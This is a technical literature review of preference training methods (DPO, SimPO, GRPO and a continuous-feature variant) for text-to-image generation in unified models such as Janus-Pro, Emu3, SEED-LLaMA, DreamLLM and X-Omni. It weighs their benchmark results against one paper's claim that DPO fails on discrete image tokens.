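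*HermesFlow* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a closer comparison because it used DPO itself on a unified model. It applied DPO to understanding and generation together a year before Rao and Rachuri wrote that no earlier work had done so. It starts from Show-o, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that generates discrete image tokens by filling in masked positions. For each of 5,000 prompts, Show-o generated several images and then answered questions about them. The image with the most correct answers became the chosen image, and the one with the fewest became the rejected image.

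Yang and colleagues trained for 3,000 steps with a batch size of 4 and an initial learning rate 20 times Rao and Rachuri's. DPO on the image pairs alone raised GenEval from 0.53 to 0.70 and DPG-Bench from 67.5 to 70.0. Training jointly on images and captions gave almost the same scores.

These results show that DPO can learn from pairs of images made of discrete tokens, so the codebook alone doesn't prevent such learning. They don't contradict Rao and Rachuri's narrowest conclusion, which concerns models that generate image tokens one after another. The gains are also mostly in following the prompt, as expected when the pairs come from questions about what an image contains.

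### How large an improvement the test could detect

Even if DPO had slightly improved Janus-Pro's images, the evaluation might have missed it. CLIPScore varies a lot from one image to the next, with a standard deviation of about 3.6. Rao and Rachuri report a standard error of 0.260 for the average of the untrained model, based on 200 images, and 0.147 for the model trained on images, based on 600. The standard error of the difference is

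√(0.260² + 0.147²) = 0.299

A difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.59, to be significant at the usual 5% level. Any smaller measured gain would therefore have counted as no improvement. A real gain would have to be about 0.84 to have an 80% chance of being detected.

CLIPScore changed by −0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to +0.5. This rules out a large improvement in CLIPScore from this training run, but not one the size of HermesFlow's. The final HermesFlow model's score on a similar measure rose by only 0.45, from 30.63 to 31.08, although its GenEval score improved from 0.53 to 0.69. The evaluation of Janus-Pro could easily have missed a gain that small, and Rao and Rachuri didn't run GenEval.

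The existing images might allow a more sensitive test. The averages from the three random seeds differed by only about 0.04, much less than one would expect if each run had used a different set of 200 prompts. If the prompts were the same, comparing each prompt's images from before and after training would remove most of the variation. This might detect a much smaller gain, or show that the small decline was real.

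The other measures are inconclusive. FID was between 157 and 161 for all methods, but each calculation used only 200 images per run, which is too few for FID to be reliable. Zheng and colleagues used 50,000. PickScore didn't change, which is more informative because PickScore is designed to predict human preferences.

CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its caption, not the image's overall quality, and CLIP also helped select the training pairs. The experiment therefore tested composition and anatomy only indirectly, and nobody compared the images by eye.

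### What larger datasets might change

Rao and Rachuri acknowledge several of these gaps. They say that pairs labelled by people might provide a stronger signal, that training more of the network or using a different preference loss might change the outcome, and that human evaluation would add evidence. They didn't test datasets of more than 10,000 pairs, but predict that these would fail in the same way because each pair would still give the model too little information.

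More preference pairs could still help, because weak evidence can add up. Suppose a coin lands on heads 53% of the time. After 288 tosses, the typical error in the measured share is about 3 percentage points, so the coin is hard to tell from a fair one. After 10,000 tosses, the error is about half a point and the bias is obvious, though each toss is no more informative than before. More pairs would fail only if they had nothing useful in common, or if the model couldn't represent what they had in common. The chain rule gives no reason to expect that the model couldn't represent it, and other DPO runs with thousands of pairs did improve Janus-Pro's images.

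## Janus-Pro with 5,600 preference pairs, and Emu3: gains on discrete tokens

Three other groups trained Janus-Pro on preferences between images, and its scores rose each time. Tong, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to Rao and Rachuri's in *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT*, trying both DPO and GRPO on the same prompts.

Janus-Pro generated four images for each of the 5,600 training prompts in T2I-CompBench, and a reward model scored them. The highest-scoring image became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, giving one pair per prompt. For GRPO, Janus-Pro generated groups of four images during training, and the same reward model scored them. Both methods took between two and four hours on eight GPUs, including image generation and scoring.

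The experiment used five different rewards: HPS, ImageReward, UnifiedReward, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge images against their prompts, and T2I-CompBench's own scoring method.

| Reward | T2I-CompBench, DPO | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | GenEval, DPO | GenEval, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 38.56 | 38.56 | 78.04 | 78.04 |
| HPS | 53.90 | 50.49 | 77.31 | 79.18 |
| ImageReward | 55.67 | 49.76 | 77.67 | 79.26 |
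| UnifiedReward | 53.91 | 48.01 | 80.03 | 80.99 |
| Fine-tuned judge | 55.10 | 53.11 | – | – |
| T2I-CompBench's own scoring | 57.81 | 50.01 | 78.86 | 79.44 |

DPO raised the T2I-CompBench average by 15 to 19 points, depending on the reward. The highest score is the least informative, because the reward used to train that model was also the test metric. But even with HPS, a reward unrelated to the benchmark, the gain was 15 points. DPO also beat GRPO with every reward, so on the benchmark that supplied the training prompts, a fixed set of pairs did better than the on-policy training that Rao and Rachuri recommend.

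### Gains that only partly carry over

DPO's effect was less clear on GenEval, where the overall score changed by between −0.7 and +2.0 points. GenEval's prompts are short and follow a template ("a photo of ..."), while the training prompts describe more elaborate scenes. The test has only about 550 prompts, so the score is uncertain by roughly a point or more, and most of these changes could be chance.

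Scores for individual categories also changed more than the overall score, some rising and others falling. With HPS as the reward, DPO raised the score for putting colours on the right objects from 63.5 to 70.3, but lowered counting from 54.4 to 48.1 and position from 76.3 to 67.3. GRPO with the same reward barely changed the colour score, at 63.0, and raised counting to 60.6 and position to 78.8. Each category has only about a hundred prompts, but GRPO improved counting and position with all four rewards tested on GenEval, whereas DPO lowered position with all four and counting with three.

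The reward models don't fully explain this. When Tong and colleagues used HPS to pick the best of four images from Janus-Pro without preference training, the GenEval score rose to 82.1, higher than after any of the training runs in the table. So Janus-Pro could already generate better images for these prompts, and HPS could identify them, but DPO on a different kind of prompt didn't make them much more likely.

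Performance improved with more varied pairs, built from additional prompts that GPT-4o wrote in the style of T2I-CompBench. As these prompts doubled and then tripled the training set, the GenEval score after DPO with HPS rose from 77.3 to 78.9 and then 79.3, while the T2I-CompBench average rose by only 0.4 in total. Generating more images per prompt widens the gap between the best and the worst. GenEval reached 79.2 with eight images per prompt but fell to 75.3 with 16. Tong and colleagues attribute the fall to bias, because the most extreme of 16 scores is more likely to reflect a quirk of the reward model than a real difference between the images.

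### Pairs that differ in one detail

Picking the best and worst of several images can also produce pairs that a model learns little from. If the prompt asks for a blue house and a purple cat, and both images show a blue house with a white cat, the score will still rank one above the other. In *OSPO*, Kim and colleagues (2025) call a pair ambiguous if both images get the same parts of the prompt right and the same parts wrong. They examined 16,000 pairs that Janus-Pro had both generated and judged, and found ambiguous ones in every prompt category.

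Their method, OSPO, makes the difference between the images deliberate:

1. Janus-Pro writes a prompt and up to three altered versions of it. An alteration replaces a detail, swaps two details or drops one. The blue house and purple cat might become a purple house and a blue cat.
2. It expands the original and the altered prompt together, so that both describe the same background, and generates one image from each.
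3. It breaks the original prompt into yes-or-no questions and answers them for both images. The pair is dropped from the data if the image meant to be better scores too low, or if the image meant to be worse passes every question.
4. If several pairs survive for one prompt, only the pair whose chosen image fits the prompt best goes into training.

This left about 20,000 pairs. Most of the experiments used SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model:

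loss = −log σ(β × [average log p of chosen tokens − average log p of rejected tokens] − γ)

With β = 5 and γ = 2.5, the loss is 0.693 when the average log-probability of the chosen image's tokens is 0.5 higher than that of the rejected image's. When the gap is smaller, the loss has a larger gradient. OSPO gives up to twice as much weight to tokens that cover an object named in the prompt, and it adds ordinary next-token training on the chosen images.

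The 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro improved on all eight T2I-CompBench categories. On a scale from 0 to 1, its scores rose from 0.52 to 0.86 for colour, 0.33 to 0.64 for shape, 0.41 to 0.77 for texture, and 0.17 to 0.36 for positions in the picture plane. Its GenEval score rose from 0.80 to 0.83 and its DPG-Bench score from 83.8 to 85.6.

Oh and colleagues also replaced SimPO with DPO and kept the rest of the method. The average score for colour, shape and texture rose from 0.418 to 0.700, compared with 0.756 for SimPO, and GenEval rose from 0.796 to 0.808.

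They partly agree with Rao and Rachuri. They argue that a token-level reward alone can't effectively enforce an object's shape, its geometry or the layout of a picture, and they added ordinary next-token training to make up for this. But the next-token loss is also an average with one term per token, so it has the same form as the loss it is supposed to correct. Their tests suggest that SimPO, the preference loss, produced much of the improvement in layout. SimPO alone raised the average layout score, which covers positions and counting, from 0.292 to 0.416, and next-token training added another 0.02. Next-token training helped mainly on GenEval, where SimPO alone had lowered the score slightly, to 0.785, and the combination reached 0.827.

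### Scoring an image by how well it predicts its prompt

A unified model can judge its own images without answering any questions. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multimodal Understanding and Generation with Dual Self-rewards*, reverse the task. They give Janus-Pro one of its images and calculate how probable the original prompt is as a description:

score = (1/T) × [log p(w₁ | image) + log p(w₂ | w₁, image) + … + log p(w_T | w₁ … w_T₋₁, image)]

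Here w₁ to w_T are the tokens of the prompt. If the prompt asks for a purple cat and the image shows a white one, the word "purple" becomes improbable and the score falls. Janus-Pro generates eight images per prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring images form a pair for SimPO. The pairs come from the current model, so the training is on-policy. The experiment doesn't test whether a fixed set of pairs would have done as well.

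Five passes through the 5,600 T2I-CompBench prompts raised the average on that benchmark by 11.7 points. GenEval rose from 0.79 to 0.84, mostly because counting improved from 0.57 to 0.70. GRPO with the same scores did slightly worse. Hong and colleagues suspect that the scores are noisy and that using only the extremes removes some of the noise.

The same experiment included joint training on images and answers, and the joint model kept both gains. Rao and Rachuri had lost the gain in understanding when they tried joint training with equal weights. The joint model's colour score on T2I-CompBench was 0.777, against 0.782 after training on images alone. On LLaVA-Bench, a set of open questions about pictures, it scored 81.5, against 81.4 after training on answers alone and 74.0 before training. SimPO may explain the difference from Rao and Rachuri's result. It averages over tokens instead of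 adding them up, so an image doesn't outweigh an answer just because it has 576 tokens.

### How the training differed from the run that failed

| | Rao and Rachuri | Tong and colleagues | Oh and colleagues, DPO version | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 288 | 5,600 | About 20,000 | New pairs during training, from 5,600 prompts |
| Chosen image | Real photograph | Best of four generated images | Image from the original prompt | Best of eight generated images |
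| Loss | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO | DPO, β = 0.5 | SimPO, β = 2 |
| Trained parameters | LoRA adapters of rank 64, output layer | Not reported | LoRA adapters of rank 64 | Not reported |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | Not reported | 0.00001 | 0.000003 |
| Batch size | 1 | Not reported | 128 | 128 |
| Length of training | 1,000 steps | 0.67 hours on eight GPUs | 500 steps | 5 passes |
| Change in image scores | CLIPScore −0.13 | T2I-CompBench +15 to +19 | Colour, shape and texture +28 | T2I-CompBench +12 |

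Tong and colleagues released their code, but their paper omits the settings that would matter most for this comparison, so the DPO version of OSPO is more useful. It used the same 7-billion-parameter model and adapter rank, and each run went through its pairs a little more than three times. But OSPO's learning rate was ten times as high, and each step averaged over 128 pairs instead of using one. It processed 64,000 pairs in total, counting repeats, compared with 1,000. By the earlier rough estimate for AdamW, a weight could also move about five times as far.

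These differences should matter if the image gradients in the failed run were mostly noise with a weak common direction. But nobody has changed them one at a time, so it isn't clear whether the batch size, the learning rate, the number of pairs or their quality explains the different results. OSPO's DPO run also gave extra weight to tokens on objects and probably kept the ordinary training on chosen images, which could account for part of its gain.

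The tokenizer can't explain the difference, because it was the same in all four columns. Rao and Rachuri advise practitioners that "DPO on VQ-based models with offline preferences is insufficient", but that doesn't hold for Janus-Pro itself, at least for prompt following.

### Emu3: people choose the images

Emu3's developers had already used DPO on discrete tokens in 2024, and they had people judge the images. Before DPO, the 8-billion-parameter model went through a stage of ordinary training on attractive images, which the developers had selected with HPS and two other automatic scores. According to *Emu3*, they then built the preference data in three steps:

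1. The model generated 8 to 10 images for each of a set of prompts collected from users.
2. Three people rated the images for each prompt, looking at visual appeal and at agreement with the prompt.
3. The image with the highest score became the chosen one and the image with the lowest score the rejected one.

The developers stored each image's original tokens instead of re-encoding the finished image with the tokenizer. Re-encoding could have changed some tokens, and the model would then have trained on a slightly different image from the one people rated. As in OSPO, the loss combined DPO with ordinary next-token training.

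On most automatic tests, the model after DPO scored lower:

| Measure | Emu3 | Emu3 after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| T2I-CompBench, colour | 0.611 | 0.551 |
| T2I-CompBench, shape | 0.473 | 0.464 |
| T2I-CompBench, texture | 0.618 | 0.548 |
| DPG-Bench | 80.6 | 81.6 |
| FID on COCO (lower is better) | 12.8 | 19.3 |

In the developers' human evaluation, however, DPO improved both visual quality and agreement with the prompt. The evaluation used 100 prompts, with three voters for each. The developers suggest that the preference data emphasised overall aesthetic quality, which the automatic tests don't measure. This is plausible for FID, since the pictures people like best may be more polished than ordinary photographs from COCO.

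However, the table doesn't isolate the effect of DPO. The images in the left column are 512 by 512 pixels, and those in the right column are 720 by 720, the size at which the model trained on attractive images. The change in size, and possibly that earlier stage of training, may have caused some of the decline.

People preferred the results of preference training in Emu3, even though its tokenizer turns an image of 720 by 720 pixels into about 8,100 tokens, 14 times as many as in Janus-Pro. If summing over tokens hid preferences about the whole image, we would expect the problem to be worse with more tokens. Emu3's successor still generates images by next-token prediction, and *Emu3.5* (2025) reports large-scale reinforcement learning after pretraining.

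### Following the prompt or making a better picture

Most of the gains on Janus-Pro come from giving objects the right colour, shape and texture. In the HPS run by Tong and colleagues, scores rose by 22 points for colour, 30 for shape and 27 for texture, which together made up 86% of the total gain across six categories. T2I-CompBench scores these three categories by having a vision-language model answer questions about each object, such as whether the picture shows a red book.

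Qualities such as colour are partly local. A few neighbouring tokens can make a surface red, although the model has to connect the colour with the right object. Positions are less local, but DPO also improved them on T2I-CompBench, from 20.2 to 25.3 with HPS and to 34.7 with ImageReward. DPO can evidently teach relations between distant parts of an image, even though the position scores on GenEval fell.

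OSPO can teach little about composition or anatomy, because its filter removes every pair in which the worse image also passes all the questions. Two faithful pictures that differ only in composition therefore never reach the training set. The pairs that Tong and colleagues built with HPS and ImageReward could contain such differences, since both reward models were trained on human choices. But Tong and colleagues report neither score after training and include no human ratings, so it is unclear whether the pictures became more attractive.

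Direct evidence on human preference comes from two small studies, one in the Emu3 paper and one by Oh and colleagues. Oh and colleagues asked 20 people to rate images generated from 27 prompts by the original Janus-Pro, a version trained with an earlier method called SILMM, and a version trained with their own method, OSPO. Participants scored each image from 1 to 5 on whether the objects were present, whether their attributes were right, and how natural and attractive the picture looked. OSPO came first on all three, with a smaller lead on appearance than on the other two. The OSPO model was trained with SimPO, and people may also see a picture as better made when it has the right objects in it.

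The evidence that DPO on discrete tokens improves the look of images is therefore thin, and most of it comes from Emu3. Its voters rewarded "visual appeal", which could mean composition, sharper detail or richer colour. None of these studies had people rate composition or anatomy separately.

Even OSPO, which nearly doubled the scores for shape and texture, barely changed CLIP's measure of similarity between image and caption. On 30,000 COCO captions, the CLIP score rose from 23.5 to 23.9 on Rao and Rachuri's scale. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, but as with HermesFlow, Rao and Rachuri's test could have missed a gain that small.

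## SILMM: the same preference method on discrete and continuous models

None of the preference runs on Janus-Pro or Emu3 had a matching run on a continuous model. A better test of Rao and Rachuri's claim would give a discrete and a continuous model the same kind of preferences and compare the gains. *SILMM* (Qu, Li and colleagues, December 2024) came close to this more than a year before Rao and Rachuri's study. It applied its self-training method to two discrete models, SEED-LLaMA and Emu3, and one continuous model, DreamLLM.

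In both SEED-LLaMA and DreamLLM, from 2023, a language model produces a compact description of the image and a frozen copy of Stable Diffusion generates the pixels from it. Even SEED-LLaMA, the discrete model, therefore has a diffusion decoder.

For SEED-LLaMA, Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a tokenizer that turns an image into 32 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries, as described in *Making LLaMA SEE and Draw with SEED Tokenizer*. That is at most 416 bits, about a twentieth of Janus-Pro's limit. Each token depends only on the ones before it, like a word in a sentence, rather than standing for a patch of the image. A small network converts all 32 tokens into a single vector that guides Stable Diffusion.

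DreamLLM uses continuous values instead of a codebook. *DREAMLLM* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023) gives the language model a set of learned inputs called dream queries. Qu and colleagues trained a version with 64 of them. The model's outputs at these 64 positions form a matrix of real numbers, which guides Stable Diffusion much as an encoded prompt would. These positions don't correspond to image patches either.

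### How a model makes its own preference pairs

SILMM needs no human ratings and no external reward model. The model being trained does everything in five steps:

1. It writes 16,000 prompts that combine objects, colours, shapes, numbers and positions.
2. It generates several images for each prompt.
3. It breaks each prompt into yes-or-no questions. For "a lamp behind a screwdriver", it asks whether there is a lamp, whether there is a screwdriver, and whether the lamp is behind the screwdriver.
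4. It answers the questions for each image. The image's score is the average of p(yes) − p(no). If the three differences are 0.8, 0.6 and −0.2, the score is 0.4.
5. It trains on pairs of high- and low-scoring images.

The updated model then becomes the reference model for the next round, and Qu and colleagues ran three rounds. The pairs are fixed within a round, so each round is offline, but the procedure as a whole is closer to on-policy.

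In a control experiment on DreamLLM, one round of training with the model's own scores for its images raised its DPG-Bench result from 53.9 to 61.0. With random scores instead, the result stayed at 53.9. Training on self-made images was therefore not enough, and the improvement depended on scores that distinguished better images from worse ones.

### A model with one description per prompt

Steps 2 and 5 are easy for the discrete models, because they can sample different tokens each time and DPO can use the exact probability of each sequence. DreamLLM always computes the same 64 vectors for the same prompt, so there are no alternatives to compare and no probability for DPO to raise.

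DreamLLM's images vary because Stable Diffusion starts from random noise. But comparing two images generated from the same vectors gives no reason to prefer one set of vectors to another. Qu and colleagues wanted to train the language model, and they argue that such pairs could train only the decoder. That claim seems too strong. Dong and colleagues had trained DreamLLM's language model by passing the denoising error back through the frozen Stable Diffusion, and Diffusion-DPO could in principle train it the same way, though this would have taken more compute.

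Qu and colleagues added dropout to the last few layers of the language model. Dropout sets some of a network's internal values to zero at random. Developers normally use it in training, but they kept it on during generation so that every run produced slightly different vectors. More dropout increased variety, but the images matched their prompts less well.

The probabilities are missing because of this design, not because of continuous representations in general. *BLIP3-o* (2025) describes a similar problem in models trained to predict image features by minimising squared error. These models learn the average of the possible features, and their images hardly change from one run to the next. Flow matching avoids this by starting from noise. *Linear-DPO* (2026) derives a single DPO objective for diffusion and flow matching.

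### A preference loss made of distances

DPO needs a probability, so Qu and colleagues assumed one. Let H be the matrix that the model currently outputs and H_ref the reference model's output. H_chosen and H_rejected are the matrices behind the two images in a pair. The loss, called kernel-based continuous DPO (KC-DPO), follows in four steps:

1. Pretend that the model draws its matrix from a bell curve centred on H, with the same width s in every direction. The log-probability of any matrix X is then −‖X − H‖² / (2s²) plus a constant, where ‖X − H‖² adds up the squared differences over all entries.
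2. Do the same for the reference model, with H_ref as the centre. The constants cancel in the ratio of the two probabilities.
3. Insert both ratios into the formula for the preference margin:

   M = [‖H_ref − H_chosen‖² − ‖H − H_chosen‖² + ‖H − H_rejected‖² − ‖H_ref − H_rejected‖²] / (2s²)

4. Insert M into the DPO loss, and replace the squared distance with a general distance k:

   loss = −log σ(γ × [k(H_ref, H_chosen) − k(H, H_chosen) + k(H, H_rejected) − k(H_ref, H_rejected)])

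Here γ is β / (2s²), which Qu and colleagues set to 3 in their main runs. Suppose the matrix had only one entry, with a value of 0 in the reference model, 1 for the chosen image and −1 for the rejected one. At the start H is also 0, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If H moves to 0.1, the bracket becomes 1 − 0.81 + 1.21 − 1 = 0.4, and the loss falls to −log σ(3 × 0.4), or 0.263.

With squared distances, the formula for M simplifies further. The squares of H cancel, which leaves

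M = (H − H_ref) · (H_chosen − H_rejected) / s²

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. So this version of the loss doesn't pull the output towards the chosen matrix. It pushes it along the direction from the rejected matrix to the chosen one, with a separate term for each entry.

This makes it cruder than DPO on tokens. In the earlier example of a two-token picture, people liked matching colours, and DPO could learn this because the second token's probability depended on the first. Now let red be +1 and blue −1, and let an undecided continuous model output (0, 0). The chosen matrices are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the rejected ones are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The four possible pairs give pushes of (0, 2), (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). These cancel, so the model learns nothing. In this example, the continuous model's loss can't represent a preference for a combination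 of colours, though real features are much richer and a real model rarely starts exactly in the middle.

### All three models improved

| Measure | SEED-LLaMA (discrete) | DreamLLM (continuous) | Emu3 (discrete) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPG-Bench | 47.12 → 57.31 | 53.93 → 64.22 | 74.19 → 77.45 |
| T2I-CompBench++, attributes | 19.20 → 39.60 | 22.94 → 39.94 | 44.79 → 59.71 |
| T2I-CompBench++, layout | 20.29 → 25.11 | 23.74 → 27.63 | 32.30 → 36.03 |
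| TIFA | 66.74 → 73.74 | 69.91 → 75.38 | 81.86 → 85.11 |

T2I-CompBench++ extends T2I-CompBench. Its attribute score averages colour, shape and texture, and its layout score averages positions and counting. TIFA is another test based on questions about the image.

Qu and colleagues conclude that SEED-LLaMA improved more than DreamLLM, possibly because it started lower and because discrete DPO is more stable than KC-DPO. SEED-LLaMA's percentage gains were larger, but in points the two models gained almost the same amount on DPG-Bench, 10.2 for SEED-LLaMA and 10.3 for DreamLLM. SEED-LLaMA gained somewhat more points on the other three measures.

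SEED-LLaMA made nearly all of its DPG-Bench gain in the first round, reaching 57.1, and then levelled off, while DreamLLM kept improving, from 61.0 in the first round to 64.5 in the second. SEED-LLaMA's first round is ordinary DPO on a fixed set of pairs, applied to a model that generates discrete tokens one after another, which is the setting where Rao and Rachuri's narrow claim predicts failure.

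Emu3 gained less on DPG-Bench, where it started far higher, but its attribute score rose by 15 points. Its attribute scores had fallen after its developers' own DPO stage, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because the image size changed during that stage and Qu and colleagues turned off Emu3's prompt rewriting. The judging criteria, which strongly affect what a model learns from DPO, also differed. The developers' raters considered visual appeal as well as the prompt, while SILMM's questions cover only the prompt.

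### Averaging over the whole image

The most interesting result for the dispute is a test of different distances in KC-DPO. The loss can compare the matrices position by position, or first average the 64 vectors into one and compare the averages. The distance can be Euclidean or based on the cosine, which measures only the angle between vectors and ignores their length. These are DreamLLM's scores after one round:

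| What the loss compares | Distance | Attributes | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 22.94 | 23.74 |
| Each position | Euclidean | 23.65 | 24.34 |
| Each position | Cosine | 23.97 | 24.11 |
| Average over positions | Euclidean | 26.75 | 24.70 |
| Average over positions | Cosine | 34.85 | 25.51 |

Comparing each position barely helped. Averaging and the cosine together raised the attribute score by 12 points.

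On the continuous model, a loss with a separate term for each piece of the image produced almost no improvement, while a loss based on a summary of the whole image worked. This seems to fit Rao and Rachuri's intuition, except that the codebook can't be the cause in a continuous model. The discrete models in the same trial improved about as much, even though their loss had one term per token and no averaging. Having only 32 tokens to add up might explain SEED-LLaMA's result, but Emu3 has thousands.

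Averaging is also an odd way to capture composition, because it discards the order of the positions. Swapping two of the 64 vectors would not change the average. The training signal is also identical at every position, so the loss can't push different positions in different directions. The scores are consistent with this. Nearly all of the extra gain was in colour, shape and texture, while layout rose by only 1.2 points more than with the position-by-position Euclidean loss.

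Noise is a more likely explanation. Dropout disturbs all 64 vectors, and most of the resulting differences between two matrices are probably unrelated to why one image was better. If these unrelated differences are independent, averaging over 64 positions shrinks them to an eighth of their size, while a shift shared by all positions keeps its full size. Averaging would then have an effect similar to that of a larger batch.

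Qu and colleagues found further evidence for this when they trained DreamLLM only to imitate the chosen matrices. When the model had to match them position by position, using Euclidean distance, its attribute score fell to 12.25 and its layout score to 0.75. When it had to match only their average, both scores stayed about the same. Evidently, much of the information in the individual vectors wasn't worth copying.

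The choice of pairs also mattered. DreamLLM generated 30 images per prompt, and the rejected ones normally came from the bottom of the ranking. When Qu and colleagues took them from the middle, roughly ranks 14 to 24, the attribute score reached only about 27 instead of 35 with the same loss function. So a continuous model can also learn little from pairs whose images are ranked too closely.

Some distances in the table may have done badly because the value of γ didn't suit their scale. Cosine distances never exceed 2, while Euclidean distances have no upper limit. Qu and colleagues tested several values of γ on DreamLLM but don't report which one they used for each distance.

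### What the trial leaves open

SILMM is strong evidence against the view that preference training works with continuous features but not with discrete tokens. It can't show which kind of model learns better from preferences, because SEED-LLaMA and DreamLLM also have different language models, training data and starting scores. Their preference training differed too. SEED-LLaMA trained on one pair per prompt, the best and worst of 10 images, while DreamLLM trained on 100 pairs per prompt, for twice as many steps and at about a sixth of the learning rate. Qu and colleagues chose the larger number of pairs to keep KC-DPO stable, and suggest that a continuous space needs denser data.

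DreamLLM is also unrepresentative of current continuous models. Its language model computes the 64 vectors in one go, without diffusion, and preference training doesn't update the part of the system that does use diffusion. The result is therefore weak evidence about Qwen-Image, where diffusion generates the latent itself. The preference pairs and benchmarks all concerned how well images followed the prompt, so the trial didn't assess composition or anatomy.

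### Later comparisons

Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison with preference pairs. Oh and colleagues repeated the discrete half when they used SILMM as a baseline for OSPO. On the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, SILMM raised the average for colour, shape and texture from 0.42 to 0.58 and DPG-Bench from 83.8 to 84.6, but left GenEval at 0.80. They criticised the ambiguous pairs that SILMM produces, but the method still worked, though less well than OSPO. *SRUM* (2025) comes closer to holistic quality by having models score the overall composition of their own images as well as the details, but it works with BAGEL and BLIP3-o, which are both continuous.

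*Ask, Solve, Generate* (Thawkar, Venkatraman and colleagues, June 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat. It used the same self-made rewards to train three unified models: BLIP3-o (diffusion), BAGEL (a form of flow matching) and VARGPT-v1.1 (autoregressive generation of image tokens). Each model describes a real photograph, draws a new image from the description, and answers the same questions about both images. The reward is higher when the answers match and when a caption of the new image agrees with the original description.

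GenEval scores rose by three points for all three models, from 84 to 87 for BLIP3-o, 82 to 85 for BAGEL and 53 to 56 for VARGPT-v1.1. The rewards and training schedule were the same, but the updates used token probabilities for VARGPT-v1.1 and reward-weighted denoising errors for the other two. This was reinforcement learning on newly generated images, so it doesn't test DPO on fixed pairs, and the base models again differed in much more than their image representation.

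VARGPT-v1.1 remained very weak at placing objects, with a position score that rose only from 13 to 15. Thawkar and colleagues attribute this to the limits of autoregressive generation. Their table makes this explanation doubtful, because Janus-Pro, which is also autoregressive, scores 79 on the same test without preference training.

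## X-Omni, BLIP3o-NEXT and GLM-Image: rewards on discrete tokens with a diffusion decoder

SEED-LLaMA used a diffusion model to produce pixels from discrete tokens, but with only 32 tokens per image. In 2025 and 2026, several groups built much larger systems with the same design. A language model picks discrete tokens that mostly describe what the image contains and where things are. A diffusion decoder turns these tokens into a picture, filling in texture and other fine detail. The developers trained the language model with GRPO, giving every token of a picture the same score. If discrete tokens prevented preference training from learning qualities of the whole image, this training should fail.

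### X-Omni's tokenizer and decoder

Tencent released X-Omni in July 2025. In *X-Omni*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) suspect that earlier discrete models produced poor images because errors built up from token to token, or because quantisation lost information. They set out to show that reinforcement learning could correct much of the problem.

X-Omni's tokenizer, SigLIP-VQ, starts from the SigLIP 2 encoder. The developers added a codebook and trained the result on image understanding, together with a small language model. Unlike LlamaGen's tokenizer, it was not trained to reconstruct images. The codebook has 16,384 vectors, as in Janus-Pro. Each vector has 2,048 numbers instead of 8, but a token still carries at most 14 bits.

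The language model is Qwen2.5-7B, with extra layers before and after the original ones. These extra layers process only image tokens. The model generates the image's height and width, then its tokens in sequence. The decoder is FLUX.1-dev, an existing text-to-image diffusion model. The developers added a layer that feeds the tokens' vectors into the middle of this network, and trained the decoder to rebuild real images from their tokens. Encoders like SigLIP lose a lot of texture, so the decoder has to supply much of it.

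Tokens that carry meaning also seem to reduce the need for guidance, which runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. Janus-Pro and Emu3 need guidance to produce good images, but X-Omni's language model does about as well without it. Sampling without guidance also makes GRPO simpler, because guided sampling draws tokens from a different distribution than the one that training updates.

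### 200 steps of GRPO

For reinforcement learning, Geng and colleagues collected 180,000 prompts. Of these, 80,000 came from users of the image generator Midjourney, 50,000 asked for lettering, and 50,000 described natural images. X-Omni generated 16 images per prompt, and the reward was a weighted sum of four kinds of score:

- HPSv2, a version of HPS, judges the image at only 224 by 224 pixels.
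- UnifiedReward also estimates human preference, and the developers added it because X-Omni's images are much larger than that.
- Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a vision-language model, judges whether the image matches the prompt.
- Two text-recognition programs read the lettering and compare it with the requested words.

The decoder stayed fixed throughout. Any lasting improvement in the pictures therefore had to come from the choice of tokens.

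X-Omni's training used the same learning rate, 0.000001, as Rao and Rachuri's failed DPO run on Janus-Pro, but it ran for 200 steps instead of 1,000, with a batch size of 512 instead of a single pair. X-Omni learned from about 100,000 images if the batch size counts images, or about 1.6 million if it counts prompts. Rao and Rachuri's run processed 2,000 images, counting repeats. The comparison isn't exact, because they trained only adapters and the output layer, but it fits the suspicion that their gradients were too noisy.

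### Better than the best of many samples

Geng and colleagues measured X-Omni's progress against best-of-N sampling, in which a model generates N images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. This is a demanding standard, because if the rewards follow a bell curve, the best of 16 images will typically lie about 1.8 standard deviations above the average. During reinforcement learning, X-Omni's reward quickly passed the best-of-N result of the original model and kept rising.

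Tong and colleagues had found the reverse on Janus-Pro, but they picked images with HPS and tested them with GenEval. X-Omni's curve shows the same reward that training maximised, so some of its rise may reflect quirks of the reward models.

Reinforcement learning rarely beats best-of-N so clearly in language models, and Geng and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. One is that ordinary training never coordinates the language model with the decoder, since each learns separately from real images, and only reinforcement learning scores what they produce together. The other is that image features are local and spatially complex, so a score for the whole image draws on information from many regions at once, which would make learning efficient.

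Rao and Rachuri treat image quality as global. Geng and colleagues think almost the opposite, that quality is spread over many local regions and a whole-image score captures all of them. Neither paper tests its claim. Since a single score doesn't show how much each region contributed to it, it isn't obvious why learning from it should be efficient.

The lack of coordination is a more convincing explanation. Training that fixes it could beat best-of-N because it can make each kind of error rarer, rather than only selecting among whole images. Suppose an image has 1,000 tokens, and each has a 0.5% chance of causing a visible flaw after decoding. The average image then has five flaws, and the best of 16 still has one or two. If training lowers the chance to 0.1% per token, the average image has only one flaw, without any selection.

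### Generated tokens differ from real ones

A decoder trains on tokens that the tokenizer computed from real images. When generating images, it receives tokens that a language model picked, including combinations that no real image would produce. Next-token training does little to prevent this, because its loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. If the model picks a wrong token whose codebook vector is very close to the correct one, the picture may look unchanged, but the loss is the same as for a token that ruins the patch. *REAR* (2025) therefore measures the share of correct tokens separately from the decoded picture's similarity to the original.

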